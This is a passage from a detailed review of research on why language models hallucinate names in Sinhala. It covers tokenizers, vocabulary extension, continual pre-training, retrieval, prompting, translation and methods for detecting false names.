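Meister's explanation applies to languages the model has never learned. A tokenizer specialised in other languages has no long tokens for such a language and falls back on bytes or other very short pieces. The model's predictions are then vague but fairly well calibrated. A tokenizer with broader coverage may have longer tokens that happen to fit the text, but the model learned what follows them from other languages, so it makes confident, wrong predictions. These raise bits per byte sharply. A vague prediction that gives the right continuation a probability of 1/4 adds 2 bits, while a confident mistake that gives it only 1/64 adds 6.

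The explanation is plausible, but the reversal is not very robust. When Meister measured fertility on web pages instead of translated sentences, the correlation shrank to -0.37 and was no longer significant. Sinhala counts as an untrained language in this test because none of the 31 trained languages uses its script. Most large models have been trained on at least some Sinhala, so they probably fall between the two cases.

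Fertility has even less support as a predictor of performance on actual tasks. Lopardo, Salim and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance*, examined 159 models in nine languages, none of them Sinhala. One group came from *TokSuite* (2025), a set of 14 models that differ only in their tokenizers. Within each language, the best and worst of these differed by 3.4 to 8.0 points on average across tests. The tokenizer clearly mattered, but neither fertility nor any other simple property predicted which models would do well across languages and tasks.

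The *TokSuite* models also trained on the same number of tokens, so the amount of text differed between them. As with runs A and B, this could account for part of the difference in their results.

### More tokens than the text can support

The tokenizer and the amount of text also affect each other. Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026), in *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, varied a language's share of the tokenizer's training sample separately from its share of the model's training text. They trained 123 models with 54 tokenizers in a larger study that builds on *TokEval*.

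The choice of tokenizer made more difference in languages with less training text. Leaving a language out of the tokenizer's sample worsened prediction in all 31 languages. Low-resource languages did not benefit from a larger share of the sample, although both results suggested they would.

In one test, the researchers gave 30 languages equal shares of the tokenizer's sample but left the model's training text as uneven as before. With all five kinds of tokenizer they tried, average prediction got worse for the 15 languages that had previously had the smallest shares, even though the change should have helped those languages.

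In another test, the researchers reversed the shares of the sample, so that languages with the least training text generally got the largest shares. Tamil received the largest share, and its result worsened the most, rising by 0.267 bits per byte. By comparison, training the tokenizer on English alone raised the average over all 31 languages by only 0.039.

Meister and colleagues suspect that there was too little text to train the new tokens. A model learns the numbers that represent a token only from text in which the token appears. Suppose a tokenizer has 300 tokens for a language, and the language's training text comes to 3 million tokens. Each of the 300 then appears 10,000 times on average. With 15,000 longer tokens, the same text might come to 1.5 million tokens, and each of the 15,000 would appear only 100 times on average.

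Repeating text during training made the problem worse. The main models went through their text two to three times. When the researchers used enough text to avoid repetition, Tamil's score still rose, but only by 0.14.

These results are consistent with the benefit Regmi and colleagues found for Nepali. Their models were apparently trained on about as much Nepali as English, which gave them plenty of text for learning the new Nepali tokens. Sinhala makes up a tiny share of the training text in most large models, so its position is closer to Tamil's. On this evidence, a better tokenizer can help less, or even do harm, when training text is scarce.

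Meister and colleagues also found that the link between compact tokenization and better prediction mostly disappeared after they adjusted for how much text each model was trained on. The link remained significant under only one of four adjustment methods. This agrees with run C in the Nepali experiment and suggests that earlier studies may have attributed an effect of more training text to the tokenizer.

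### What each study measured

Studies by Oji and colleagues and by Jang and colleagues found that missing training text and badly placed tokenizer cuts can each do damage. How much each contributes to wrong names in Sinhala is unknown, because none of the studies discussed here counted invented names in any language.

| Study | What varied | What stayed the same | What it measured | Counted hallucinations? |
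|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lundin and colleagues | Language and model, with no separate change to tokenizer or text | Questions | Multiple-choice accuracy | No |
| Yoo and colleagues | Language | Model, with a statistical adjustment for web share | Internal representation of a persona | No |
| Arnett and Bergen | Language, tokenizer and amount of text, partly together | General type of model | Prediction of text | No |
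| Oji and colleagues | Persian sentences about chosen subjects | Tokenizer and architecture | Choice among five answers | No |
| Regmi and colleagues, tokenizers | Splitting rule and share of Nepali | Vocabulary size and size of sample | Tokens per word | No |
| Regmi and colleagues, models | Splitting rule and amount of training | Architecture and seed | Bits per byte | No |
| Meister | Tokenizer | Architecture and mixture of training text | Bits per byte and grammar tests | No |
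| Lopardo and colleagues | Tokenizer | Architecture within each group of models, apart from vocabulary size | Scores on many tasks | No |
| Meister and colleagues | Tokenizer, including each language's share of its sample | Architecture and, in the main comparison, training text | Bits per byte and some task scores | No |
| Jang and colleagues | Where the cuts fall in a phrase | Phrase and model | Failure to repeat the phrase | Yes, but only as failed repetition |

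## Do a new tokenizer and more Sinhala text help?

Further training on Sinhala text makes a model better at Sinhala. Adding Sinhala tokens reduces the computation needed to process Sinhala text, but in the best controlled test, which used Nepali, models with added tokens predicted text slightly worse than models without them that were trained on the same text. None of the projects described here reports counting false names before and after these changes.

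Sinhala has too little text to train a large model from scratch, so developers usually adapt an existing one. They can continue its pre-training on Sinhala text (continual pre-training), add Sinhala tokens to its tokenizer (vocabulary extension), or do both.

### How developers add tokens

Vocabulary extension usually takes four steps:

1. Train a second tokenizer on Sinhala text.
2. Append the tokens that the original tokenizer lacks, along with the merges that build them.
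3. Give each new token an embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model.
4. Continue pre-training, so that the model learns what the new tokens mean and when to write them.

The third step matters because the model has never seen the new tokens. Developers can start each embedding with random numbers, but a common alternative is to average the embeddings of the k old tokens that used to spell the same text:

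e_new = (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_k) / k

A new token for Kurunegala would then start as the average of the fragments the model already uses for the name. The average ignores order, so two names built from the same fragments in different orders would start identical, and only training could separate them.

Yamaguchi, Villavicencio and Aletras (2024), in *How Can We Effectively Expand the Vocabulary of LLMs*, compared several ways to set the starting values of new tokens in ten languages, including Sinhala. They added 100 tokens per language to Llama 2, trained it on 30,000 sentences, and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each step. Perplexity in Sinhala was 8.7 with random starting values, 8.1 with averages, and 8.0 with averages weighted by how the old tokenizer splits words in real sentences.

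A token can also be in the vocabulary but never be used. *Writing-System-Level Tokenizer Adaptation for Byte-Level BPE* (Didenko, 2026) gives a Ukrainian example. To build the token "країн", a new merge has to join "краї" and "н". But an older merge joins "ї" and "н" first, so "краї" never forms and the new merge never applies. The solution is to check how the old merges split a string and build the new token from those pieces.

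The pre-tokenization rule is a bigger obstacle in many models. The Llama 3 and Qwen3 tokenizers split Sinhala words at vowel signs, and new merges can't join the pieces. In *Merge-Based Vocabulary Extension Stalls at the Pre-Tokenizer*, Chaudhary (2026) added up to 32,000 merges to each tokenizer, both with the original rule and with one that keeps vowel signs within words. The table gives the number of Sinhala tokens for each token of the English translation.

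| Tokenizer | Original | New merges, old rule | New merges, repaired rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 8.63 | 2.30 | 1.20 |
| Qwen3 | 6.88 | 2.33 | 1.24 |

Repairing the rule without adding merges does almost nothing, at least in Nepali, because the old merges still produce the old fragments.

*SinLlama* gets around the rule in a different way. According to Chaudhary, it registers 11,080 Sinhala strings that the software looks for before it applies the rule. This produces fewer tokens than merges alone could, but the search ignores word boundaries. When Chaudhary tried the same method in Nepali, 21% of the matches started in the middle of a word. In Sinhala, Kurunegala ends with ගල, the word for "rock", so a tokenizer of this kind could split ගල from the rest of the name.

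### Learning Sinhala without losing English

Continual pre-training adjusts the same parameters that hold what the model learned from English, so it can damage that knowledge. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

*End-to-End Adaptation of LLMs for Low-Resource Languages* (Sandaruwan, Fonseka and colleagues, 2026) describes adapting Llama 3.1 to Sinhala at the University of Moratuwa. After training on Sinhala alone, the model's answers in other languages became much worse. Mixtures with more than 80% Sinhala weakened its reasoning, so the researchers settled on 60% Sinhala and 40% mostly English text. They also froze the model's intermediate layers and trained only the embeddings and the output layer. They say the model kept its English ability, but they report scores only for Sinhala questions.

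In Chaudhary's tests, a small Llama model predicted English text a little over 1% worse after training on equal amounts of Nepali and English. A small Qwen model got slightly better at predicting English with a low learning rate, which means smaller adjustments at each training step, and slightly worse with a higher one.

Forgetting could affect names in Sinhala too. Models seem to retrieve many facts through English, so a model that loses an English fact may also lose the Sinhala answer that depended on it. Testing the same names in both languages before and after training would show whether this happens.

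### SinLlama

*SinLlama* combines both methods. Its developers extended the tokenizer of Llama-3-8B and continued its pre-training on 10.7 million Sinhala sentences. They then fine-tuned both SinLlama and ordinary Llama models on labelled examples of three tasks: sorting texts by writing style, news category and sentiment. The table gives F1 scores out of 100.

| Model | Writing style | News category | Sentiment |
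|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 24.5 | 19.0 | 36.3 |
| SinLlama | 7.5 | 15.6 | 22.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned | 49.5 | 61.1 | 59.4 |
| Llama-3-8B chat version, fine-tuned | 42.3 | 47.8 | 68.8 |
| SinLlama, fine-tuned | 58.9 | 86.4 | 72.5 |

Fine-tuned SinLlama did best on every task. It beat the best Llama by 25 points on news, in a test of 333 articles, but by less than 4 points on sentiment. Without fine-tuning, it did worse than Llama on all three tasks and found only 4.4% of the right writing-style labels, which suggests that it often answered with something that wasn't on the list.

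These tests can't detect invented names, because the right answer is always one of a few labels. A model can recognise an article as political without knowing who any of the ministers are. The developers changed the tokenizer and the training text together, so the scores don't show which change helped.

### The University of Moratuwa's model

Sandaruwan and colleagues' model got more public attention. A Sri Lankan newspaper report, The Morning's *SL AI research team trains working Sinhala LLM* (2026), says the model scored 4.5 out of 5 in a "blind evaluation", against 1 for the original Llama 3.1. The report also mentions about 35,000 new tokens, a cut from 91 to 23 tokens per sentence, and a dataset of four billion tokens.

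The cut in tokens is believable, and it is close to the limit for this method because Sandaruwan and colleagues copied Llama's pre-tokenization rule into their new tokenizer. Chaudhary's figures for Llama 3 imply that new merges under that rule should reduce 91 tokens to about 24. With a repaired rule, the same sentences would take about 13.

The four billion tokens refer to a set of 3.6 million questions and answers for the later instruction training, not the text used for continual pre-training. The number also looks too high, because the set takes up 3.86 gigabytes, which would mean about one token per byte. At 17 bytes per Sinhala word, the set holds roughly 230 million words.

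Continual pre-training used about 30.7 million tokens, about 18 million of them Sinhala if the 60% share was counted in tokens. The 35,707 new tokens in the vocabulary could therefore have appeared at most about 500 times each on average, and the rare ones far less often. Their embeddings started as random numbers, and the later instruction training apparently didn't adjust them. A token that occurs mainly in the name of a small town would have had very little training.

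In the blind evaluation, another language model, DeepSeek-V3, compared the two models' answers to 20 prompts and scored their coherence, relevance and grammar. Its instructions did not mention truth, so a fluent answer full of invented names could have scored 5.

One of the published examples may contain an invented citation. Asked how AI affects education, the Moratuwa model cited a study as "ProQuest, 2023", and the judge gave the answer 4 out of 5. ProQuest is a company whose databases hold dissertations and journal articles, so the citation doesn't identify any study. Sandaruwan and colleagues mention the citation as part of a good answer and don't say whether they looked for the study. They also report better factual correctness on some questions, but give no count.

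The Morning also reports that perplexity fell by almost 90%. The researchers measured both models with the extended tokenizer, so the tokens were the same for each. But this is unfair to the original Llama, because its embeddings for the new tokens were still random. A fairer test would let each model use its own tokenizer and compare bits per byte.

The perplexities are implausible, and a mistake in the measurement seems likely. They fell from 231 million to 24 million, but a model that guessed evenly among all 163,000 tokens in the vocabulary would have a perplexity of 163,000. The finished model's perplexity is about 150 times higher than that, which is hard to reconcile with the coherent Sinhala in the examples. The researchers attribute the high starting value to near-even guessing, but that would give a perplexity near 163,000.

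On 50 other questions, ROUGE and BLEU scores fell after the adaptation, while METEOR rose slightly. All three are standard measures of word overlap with a reference answer. A good answer can score low because it is worded differently, so the lower scores are weak evidence against the model. These measures also don't measure factual accuracy.

*HelaLM-4B*, the developers' description of a Sinhala version of Google's Gemma 3, reports a larger blind comparison on 300 Sinhala prompts, in which the new model was preferred 277 times and the original 23 times. The new model also improved on every multiple-choice knowledge test the developers tried. Those results are better evidence of knowledge than a fluency score, but they don't measure how often the model invents names.

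### Was it the text or the tokens?

Yamaguchi and colleagues come closest to answering this for Sinhala. They trained Llama 2 on the same 30,000 sentences with and without 100 new tokens. For summaries, the original model scored 26 on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference summary. Training on the text alone raised the score to 27, and training with the new tokens as well raised it to 29 or 30. However, the text-only score varied a lot between training runs, so the difference between 27 and 30 may be chance. For translation into Sinhala, every version scored below 10 out of 100 on a measure of shared character strings, so none could translate usefully. They also added only 100 tokens, compared with Moratuwa's 35,707.

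*Dynamics of Meaning* (2026) uses a similar design with much newer models, continuing the training of Llama 3.1 and SinLlama on Sinhala with and without added words. It studies how the meanings of Sinhala words have changed over time, so it doesn't test names.

The most informative comparison is Chaudhary's in Nepali. Chaudhary trained two small models on one gigabyte each of Nepali and English text, using either the original tokenizer or one with 32,000 new merges under the old or the repaired rule. The table gives bits per byte on unseen Nepali text (lower is better).

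| Version | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 0.766 | 0.852 |
| More text, original tokenizer | 0.471 | 0.501 |
| More text, new tokens, old rule | 0.483 | 0.561 |
| More text, new tokens, repaired rule | 0.509 | 0.570 |

The additional text improved results greatly. Adding new tokens reduced that gain, and the repaired rule, which produces the fewest tokens, gave the worst results.

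This is partly due to training time. The repaired rule splits the same text into fewer tokens, so the model trains for fewer steps. When Chaudhary repeated about 35% of the data to match the number of steps used with the old rule, the repaired version did slightly better than the old-rule version in Qwen and slightly worse in Llama. The original tokenizer still did best. In Qwen, the model with the original tokenizer was already ahead of the finished repaired version after the same number of steps, when it had seen only about half as much text.

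The repaired rule improved Nepali prediction in Regmi and colleagues' experiment, but they trained their models from scratch, so every token started untrained. Chaudhary's models had already learned to process Nepali in fragments and had to learn 32,000 replacements from one gigabyte of text. The gap might close with more training. Chaudhary cites an earlier study in which models for computer code needed about 50 billion tokens to recover from a new tokenizer. FineWeb2 contains only about 1.7 billion tokens of Sinhala, even with GPT-4o's tokenizer.

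For a developer who wants better Sinhala from an existing model, more text therefore looks like the safer choice, while new tokens mainly save money and space in the context window. The evidence is limited, though, because the models tested were tiny and scored close to guessing on a reading test. Longer tokens could still reduce misspelled names while making average prediction slightly worse.

### Tokenizers that start from syllables

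Velayuthan and Sarveswaran propose Grapheme Pair Encoding, a tokenizer designed for scripts like Sinhala. It merges units as BPE does, but starts from graphemes, which Unicode treats as single characters for the reader, instead of bytes. The "ku" in Kurunegala is one grapheme, so no token can separate the consonant from its vowel sign.

Graphemes can still divide a consonant cluster. By Unicode's usual rules, the "Sri" in "Sri Lanka" is two graphemes, with the break after the invisible joiner. Darshana therefore starts from whole written syllables and defines a Sinhala syllable that begins with a consonant by this pattern:

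`C(HZ?C)*(P|H)?M?`

C stands for a consonant, H for the sign that silences its built-in vowel, Z for the joiner, P for a vowel sign and M for a final sign, such as the one for a nasal sound. A question mark makes an item optional, and the asterisk allows the bracketed part to occur any number of times. "Ku" is C, P and "Sri" is C, H, Z, C, P, so both fit the pattern and stay whole. Kurunegala starts as five units instead of 24 bytes.

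Shravan's BrahmicTokenizer-131K also targets South Asian scripts, but it starts from bytes and leaves out Sinhala. The table shows how many units each tokenizer has before merging.

| Tokenizer | Starting unit | "ku" (කු) | "Sri" (ශ්‍රී) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-level BPE | Byte | 6 | 15 |
| Grapheme Pair Encoding | Grapheme | 1 | 2 |
| Darshana's tokenizer | Syllable | 1 | 1 |
| BrahmicTokenizer-131K | Byte | 6 | 15 |

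BrahmicTokenizer-131K has few or no Sinhala merges, so its counts would stay near those in the table.

Darshana's syllable-based tokenizer uses 1.27 tokens per Sinhala word, 61.7% fewer than GPT-4o's. Syllables account for only part of this reduction. The tokenizer reserves 128,000 tokens for Sinhala and Hindi, while Shravan counted only 289 Sinhala tokens in GPT-4o's vocabulary. It was also tested on sentences from the same collection as its training sentences. Ordinary BPE can greatly reduce token counts too. Chaudhary's repaired rule and new merges cut Llama 3's Sinhala tokens by 86%.

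None of the three papers seems to report a language model trained with its tokenizer, so the tokenizers' effect on names can only be inferred. If every token holds whole syllables, a model can't turn "ku" into "gu" with one wrong byte or leave a character unfinished. It could still output the wrong syllable, or join the start of Kurunegala to the end of Kuruwita. Whole-syllable tokens also wouldn't prevent Darshana's mixed-script "pāsala", because the change from Hindi to Sinhala letters falls between two syllables.

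Darshana's design may even create a new problem for names. To keep the vocabulary clean, it replaces any syllable that occurred fewer than 100 times in the training text with a marker for unknown text. This affected only 0.08% of the test text, but rare syllables are probably more common in foreign and old-fashioned names than in ordinary words. A model using this tokenizer could not read or write a name containing one of these syllables correctly, whereas a byte-level tokenizer can represent any name.

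## Can invented names be reduced or caught without retraining the model?

Someone using a finished model can't change its tokenizer or training, but they can give it documents to read, reword the prompt, ask in English, or check the names in its answer. The evidence is strongest for supplying a text that contains the answer, but somebody has to find that text first, and researchers have barely tested search in Sinhala.

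### Supplying the text

In *So, How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate on Low-Resource Languages?*, Trivedi, Shaikh and Sharma (2026) asked three models 50 Armenian questions, once with a background paragraph and once without. Armenian, like Sinhala, has its own script. HyGPT is a regional model built for Armenian. The table shows the share of answers that contradicted the reference answer.

| Model | With the paragraph | Without it |
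|---|---|---|
| HyGPT (10B) | 24% | 56% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 30% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 26% | 32% |

Each answer is worth two percentage points, so Llama's increase comes from three answers and could easily be chance. HyGPT's comes from 16.

These rates come from an automatic judge, a small language model that decides whether an answer follows from the reference, contradicts it or does neither. Only contradictions count as hallucinations. People who then read the answers often disagreed with the judge. With the paragraph supplied, they accepted nine of the 13 Llama answers that it had rejected. They also accepted 17 rejected Gemini answers, although a rate of 30% means the judge rejected only 15. The published counts are slightly inconsistent, but most of Gemini's supposed hallucinations were evidently correct answers.

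HyGPT's increase holds up better. People accepted only two of its 12 rejected answers with the paragraph and none of its 28 without it.

The judge also missed some wrong answers. With the paragraph, it missed nine from Llama and nine from Gemini, compared with 20 and 15 without the paragraph. The paragraph therefore probably helped both models more than the table shows.

Some of the disagreements were about wording. When a model was asked for another name for the Richardson-Dushman effect, its answer and the reference used different Armenian terms for thermionic emission, and the judge labeled this a contradiction. But the judge accepted "weightlifting" as the sport in which Estonia has won most of its Olympic medals, although the reference was "wrestling". The judge may have chosen "neither" so often because many references are a single word, and a whole sentence doesn't strictly follow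 from one word.

The references also contain errors. One gives Tallinn as the site of the 1980 Summer Olympics, but Tallinn hosted only the sailing. A model that answers "Moscow" without seeing the paragraph is correct but contradicts the reference. Another dates Estonia's Olympic committee to 1933, and "8 December 1923" was marked false in the human check, although the committee does date from 1923.

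### Can search find Sinhala documents?

In retrieval-augmented generation, a search program finds passages related to the question and adds them to the prompt, and the model answers from them. Most of these programs turn the question and each passage into an embedding, which here means one list of numbers for the whole text, and return the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's.

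The most direct test in Sinhala comes from Zhu, Huang and Kan (2026), in *When Does Mixing Help?*. They searched 100,000 passages with BGE-M3, a popular multilingual embedding model, and scored the first ten results out of 100, with more credit for relevant passages near the top. They then blended the embedding of each Sinhala question with that of its English version:

e = (1 − λ) × e_English + λ × e_Sinhala

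Here λ is the share of Sinhala, and the program rescales the result to a standard length. An equal blend scored 4.6 points higher on Sinhala passages than the better of the two languages alone. Adding Sinhala brought essentially no gain on English passages. So a search program that uses only the Sinhala question probably misses some Sinhala passages that an English translation could help it find.

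The gain from blending may be smaller for local names. A program had translated the Sinhala passages from English, and such programs often leave English names in Latin letters. Zhu and colleagues checked this in Chinese, where 56% of the relevant passages with Latin letters contained English names. When they removed all such passages and questions in five languages with non-Latin scripts, the average gain shrank. A Sri Lankan council's website would write its villages' names in Sinhala script, so an English question would have fewer matching words.

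Blending embeddings is also different from typing a question in two languages at once. In four other language pairs, questions that mixed words from both languages never did better than the best single-language question. Questions typed in the mixture of Sinhala and English that Cohere Labs describes may also do no better, though nobody appears to have tested them.

*Trilingual Topic Modeling of Sri Lankan Parliamentary Debates* (2026) is one of the few studies to test search on real Sri Lankan documents. It compared four embedding models on 300 speeches, using questions in English. On average, 56 to 76% of the first five results were relevant, depending on the model. That is encouraging, but 300 speeches are very few to search through, and the scores don't separate Sinhala speeches from English ones.

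In *Hybrid Approach for Information Retrieval in Sri Lankan Legal Domain*, Kasige, Kavinda and colleagues (2025) trained an embedding model to match Sinhala legal texts. Its similarity judgments were correct 57% of the time, which would be little better than guessing if half the pairs matched. They tested their retrieval system's answers only in English, on 30 questions. Its citation accuracy was 45%, compared with 58% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

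One of their examples shows that a system can give a wrong reference even after a successful search. Asked about the punishment for using counterfeit coins, the system found a section of the Penal Code about coins but quoted the penalty from another section, on counterfeit notes. Both sections are real, so the error resembles a misplaced entity.

Khmer, the language of Cambodia, also has an abugida script and little digital text. In *A Comparative Study of Language Models for Khmer Retrieval-Augmented Question Answering* (2026), BGE-M3 was the best of three embedding models at searching telecom documents. It scored 0.700 for finding the right document among the first three results, but only 0.285 for finding the right passage. A model that receives the wrong passage from the right document has text on the subject but no answer, so it may guess.

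When a collection contains several languages, search results tend to favour English. *All Languages Matter* (2026) found that, after a widely used program re-ranked the results, more than 70% of the top five documents were in English or the language of the question, averaged over 13 languages. *Enhancing Multilingual RAG Systems with Debiased Language Preference-Guided Query Fusion* (2026) reports that search programs often favour English documents even over those in the question's own language. The model that reads the results can also favour English. In *Linguistic Nepotism* (2025), models given English questions often cited an irrelevant English document instead of a relevant one in another language, and this preference was stronger when the other language had fewer resources.

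If the name of a village school's founder appears only on a Sinhala page, asking in English and searching pages in all languages together is a poor way to find the name. Searching the Sinhala pages separately should help, though none of these studies tested that in Sinhala.

### Changing the prompt

Examples in the prompt are easier to supply than documents, but their effect is inconsistent. Trivedi and colleagues also asked four models 99 questions in Burmese about mpox, a viral disease. They tried each question alone, with one or several worked examples, and with an example that included step-by-step reasoning. The table gives the percentage of answers that the automatic judge labeled as contradictions.

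| Model | Question only | One example | Several examples | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama (8B) | 19.2 | 13.1 | 7.6 | 6.2 |
| Llama (70B) | 8.1 | 5.6 | 17.1 | 9.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 11.4 | 9.2 | 8.3 | 5.0 |
| SeaLLM (1.5B) | 5.1 | 6.1 | 9.1 | 5.1 |

The small Llama model and Gemini improved steadily. The large Llama model got much worse with several examples, and the researchers could not explain why. SeaLLM's rates differ by at most four answers, so the differences may not be real. In the Armenian test, changing the prompt made almost no difference.

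Even the improvements may not come from the examples, because the longer prompts also told the models not to guess and to give only information they were certain about. The bare question did not include these instructions. Gemini's answers with reasoning contradicted the references least often, but they were also the least similar in meaning to the references. Gemini may have made fewer mistakes partly by giving less of the expected information.

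SeaLLM, a model for Southeast Asian languages, took this much further. It had the lowest rate when given only the question, despite being by far the smallest model, because 40 to 50% of its answers were very generic. Its answer about the symptoms of mpox was that the disease has many, mainly fever and skin problems, and that people should take care. Its answer about who was most at risk was "diseases, symptoms, and other disease contacts".

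The formula for the rate rewards such answers:

rate = contradictions / (contradictions + answers that follow + answers that do neither)

A test of prompts meant to reduce invented names has to count correct names as well as false ones, because a model can lower its rate of false names by giving vague answers. A model that gives 80 right answers, 10 wrong ones and 10 vague ones has a false-name rate of 10%. One that gives 10 right, 5 wrong and 85 vague is nearly useless, yet its rate is 5%.

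### Going through English

Another option is to translate the Sinhala question into English, let the model answer in English, and translate the answer back. This should help with well-known facts that the model can recall in English but not in Sinhala. In the biography study by Chataigner and colleagues, writing only the request in English already made biographies in low-resource languages more accurate.

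A brief search found no results from tests of the full round trip for Sinhala questions. The closest study is *Performance of Recent Large Language Models for a Low-Resourced Language* (2024), which had models summarise Sinhala texts both directly and by way of English. It used only three texts of about 250 words and tested models that are now old, so it provides little evidence about names.

Both translations have to preserve local names. The Sinhala name for Kandy, Mahanuwara, literally means "great city", and a program that translated it literally could send the model a question about an unnamed great city. A program that spelled the name by sound would send "Mahanuwara", which is rarer in English text than "Kandy". Names can also change when the answer is translated back. Some of the programs that Datta and colleagues tried turned the name "Spectre" into the Hindi for "ghosts".

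The chosen translator was right about 90% of the time. If both translations were that reliable and their errors were independent, about 81% of questions would go through both without a translation error. The model's own mistakes would add to the translation errors. Keeping the original Sinhala name beside its translation would at least let the reader see which place the answer is about.

Going through English also doesn't help with facts that only Sinhala sources record. It is probably worth trying for a minister or a large town, but English training text also lacks information about a village school.

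### Reading the model's uncertainty

A detector might still catch a false name that can't be prevented. Datta and colleagues, whose study includes the Irion County example, tested detectors on two Mistral and two Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used about 2,500 questions each on capitals, the countries where places are located, and official languages, in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. They also used multiple-choice questions in all of these languages except Urdu.

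One kind of detector is a probe, a very small neural network that reads some of the numbers inside the model's last layer as the model writes the first token of its answer. The probe is trained on thousands of labelled answers to recognize which patterns of numbers tend to go with wrong answers. It detects traces of the model's own uncertainty rather than checking the answer against facts.

Semantic entropy needs no access to those inner layers. The program asks the same question many times with some randomness and groups the answers by meaning. If P(C) is the total probability of the answers in group C, then

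entropy = −Σ P(C) × log₂ P(C)

If ten equally probable answers all name Kurunegala, they form one group and the entropy is 0. If they name five towns twice each, the entropy is about 2.3, which suggests guessing. The third detector, SelfCheckGPT, also compares repeated answers, but by their wording.

The table shows averages over the four models. The first row for each subject is the percentage of right answers. The other rows are AUROC scores multiplied by 100, so 50 is no better than guessing and 100 is perfect.

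| Subject | Measure | English | German | Hindi | Bengali | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | Right answers | 77 | 64 | 32 | 28 | 26 |
| | Probe | 79 | 75 | 71 | 74 | 70 |
| | Semantic entropy | 71 | 64 | 59 | 61 | 59 |
| Countries | Right answers | 78 | 51 | 34 | 28 | 27 |
| | Probe | 84 | 90 | 76 | 82 | 79 |
| | Semantic entropy | 77 | 68 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Official languages | Right answers | 81 | 74 | 41 | 31 | 38 |
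| | Probe | 83 | 86 | 83 | 82 | 86 |
| | Semantic entropy | 68 | 66 | 69 | 66 | 69 |

Answer accuracy collapsed in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu, but the probes' accuracy fell only slightly. Datta and colleagues suggest that choosing between "right" and "wrong" is easier than choosing the correct token from a huge vocabulary.

Their comparison of percentage drops makes the detectors look slightly better than they are, though, because a useless detector scores 50, not 0. On capitals, the probe fell from 29 points above guessing in English to 20 in Urdu, a loss of about a third. Semantic entropy fell from 21 points to 9, a loss of more than half and not far from the two-thirds drop in accuracy. Probes also weakened more on the multiple-choice questions, scoring 79 in English and 62 in Bengali in the humanities.

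A steady detector doesn't make the answers trustworthy either. Suppose a probe catches 65% of the wrong capitals in Urdu and wrongly flags 35% of the right ones, roughly what a score of 70 allows. If 26 of 100 answers are right, about 43 pass the check and only 17 of those are right. The check raises the share of correct answers the user sees from 26% to about 40%.

Probes trained only on English transferred badly to other languages. On capitals, a probe that reads the model's attention layer scored 70 in Urdu when its training answers were in Urdu, but 52 when they were in English. In Hindi, the score fell from 70 to 54. Training on all five languages together nearly closed the gap, with scores of 67 in Urdu and 68 in Hindi.

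Datta and colleagues explain this with a toy example. Suppose one number inside the model is near −5 for wrong answers in English and near 5 for right ones, while in Urdu it is near 10 for wrong answers and near −10 for right ones. Right and wrong answers are easy to separate within each language, but a rule based on the English values would misclassify almost every Urdu answer.

A probe for Sinhala would therefore need Sinhala answers that people or a reliable program had marked right or wrong. Datta and colleagues trained a separate probe for each subject, with about 2,000 training answers for each subject in each language. A probe also needs access to the model's internals, which companies don't give to users of commercial chatbots.

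Semantic entropy avoids the labelling but depends on recognising when two answers mean the same thing. If half of a model's answers spelled Kurunegala with the wrong "n" and the program treated the spellings as two towns, the entropy would be 1 even though every answer named the same town. A worse failure occurs when a model gives the same false name every time, because the entropy is then 0 and the method misses the error.

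### Spotting a changed name

False names look like the easiest errors to detect in *Halluverse-M3* (Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a test in English, Arabic, Hindi and Turkish. GPT-4o altered correct texts by swapping a named entity, changing a relation such as the order of events, or adding an unsupported statement. GPT-4o and other models then had to identify the kind of change. The table shows their accuracy on question answering.

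| Model and language | Entity | Relation | Added statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, English | 96.1% | 86.7% | 74.4% |
| GPT-4o, Hindi | 89.6% | 79.0% | 67.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, English | 89.8% | 78.0% | 63.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, Hindi | 81.0% | 69.5% | 56.9% |

The order was the same in all four languages, and Hindi was the hardest for every model. Swapped names were also among the easier errors for Obeysekara and Jayatilleke's Sinhala-English translation detector to catch.

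However, the models in this test were given the correct text beside the altered one. If one version has "Mertzon" and the other "Albemarle", a reader can see that a name has changed without having heard of either town. A person who asks a chatbot for a county seat has only the chatbot's answer. The test therefore supports using a model to compare an answer with a trusted document, but it is weak evidence that a model can recognise a false name without one. Abdaljalil and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o's scores may also be inflated because it was checking for errors it had made itself.

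### Looking names up

A more obvious check is to look the name up in a gazetteer or in Wikidata, a public database of facts about entities. A program would pick out the names in an answer, remove their Sinhala case endings and search for each one, allowing for common spelling variants.

Checking names against a list of places can catch "Kurunewita" but not Albemarle, which is a real town. To catch a real name used in the wrong place, a program has to check the whole fact. Wikidata can store which town is the capital of Irion County, as well as both names, so the program could compare the answer with that record.

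Thin coverage is the main limit, because the program can't tell an invented village from a real one that nobody has entered. Suppose 50 names out of 1,000 are invented, and compare two databases with made-up levels of coverage:

| Share of real names in the database | Invented names flagged | Real names flagged | Flagged names that are invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 50 | 19 | 72% |
| 70% | 50 | 285 | 15% |

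With the poorer database, about six out of seven warnings would be about real places. Users would soon learn to ignore them.

Looser matching reduces these false alarms but also lets through some wrong names. A program that accepts any name within one letter of a listed one will recognise both spellings of Kurunegala, but it will also accept "Gurunegala". A better program would show the listed spelling for the user to confirm. Invented names made of common Sinhala syllables may also happen to match a real village elsewhere.

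People's names are harder to check than place names. No gazetteer lists the founders of village schools, and most will never have a Wikidata entry. A "not found" result therefore doesn't show that such a name is invented, and the user still needs a document or someone who knows the village to check it.
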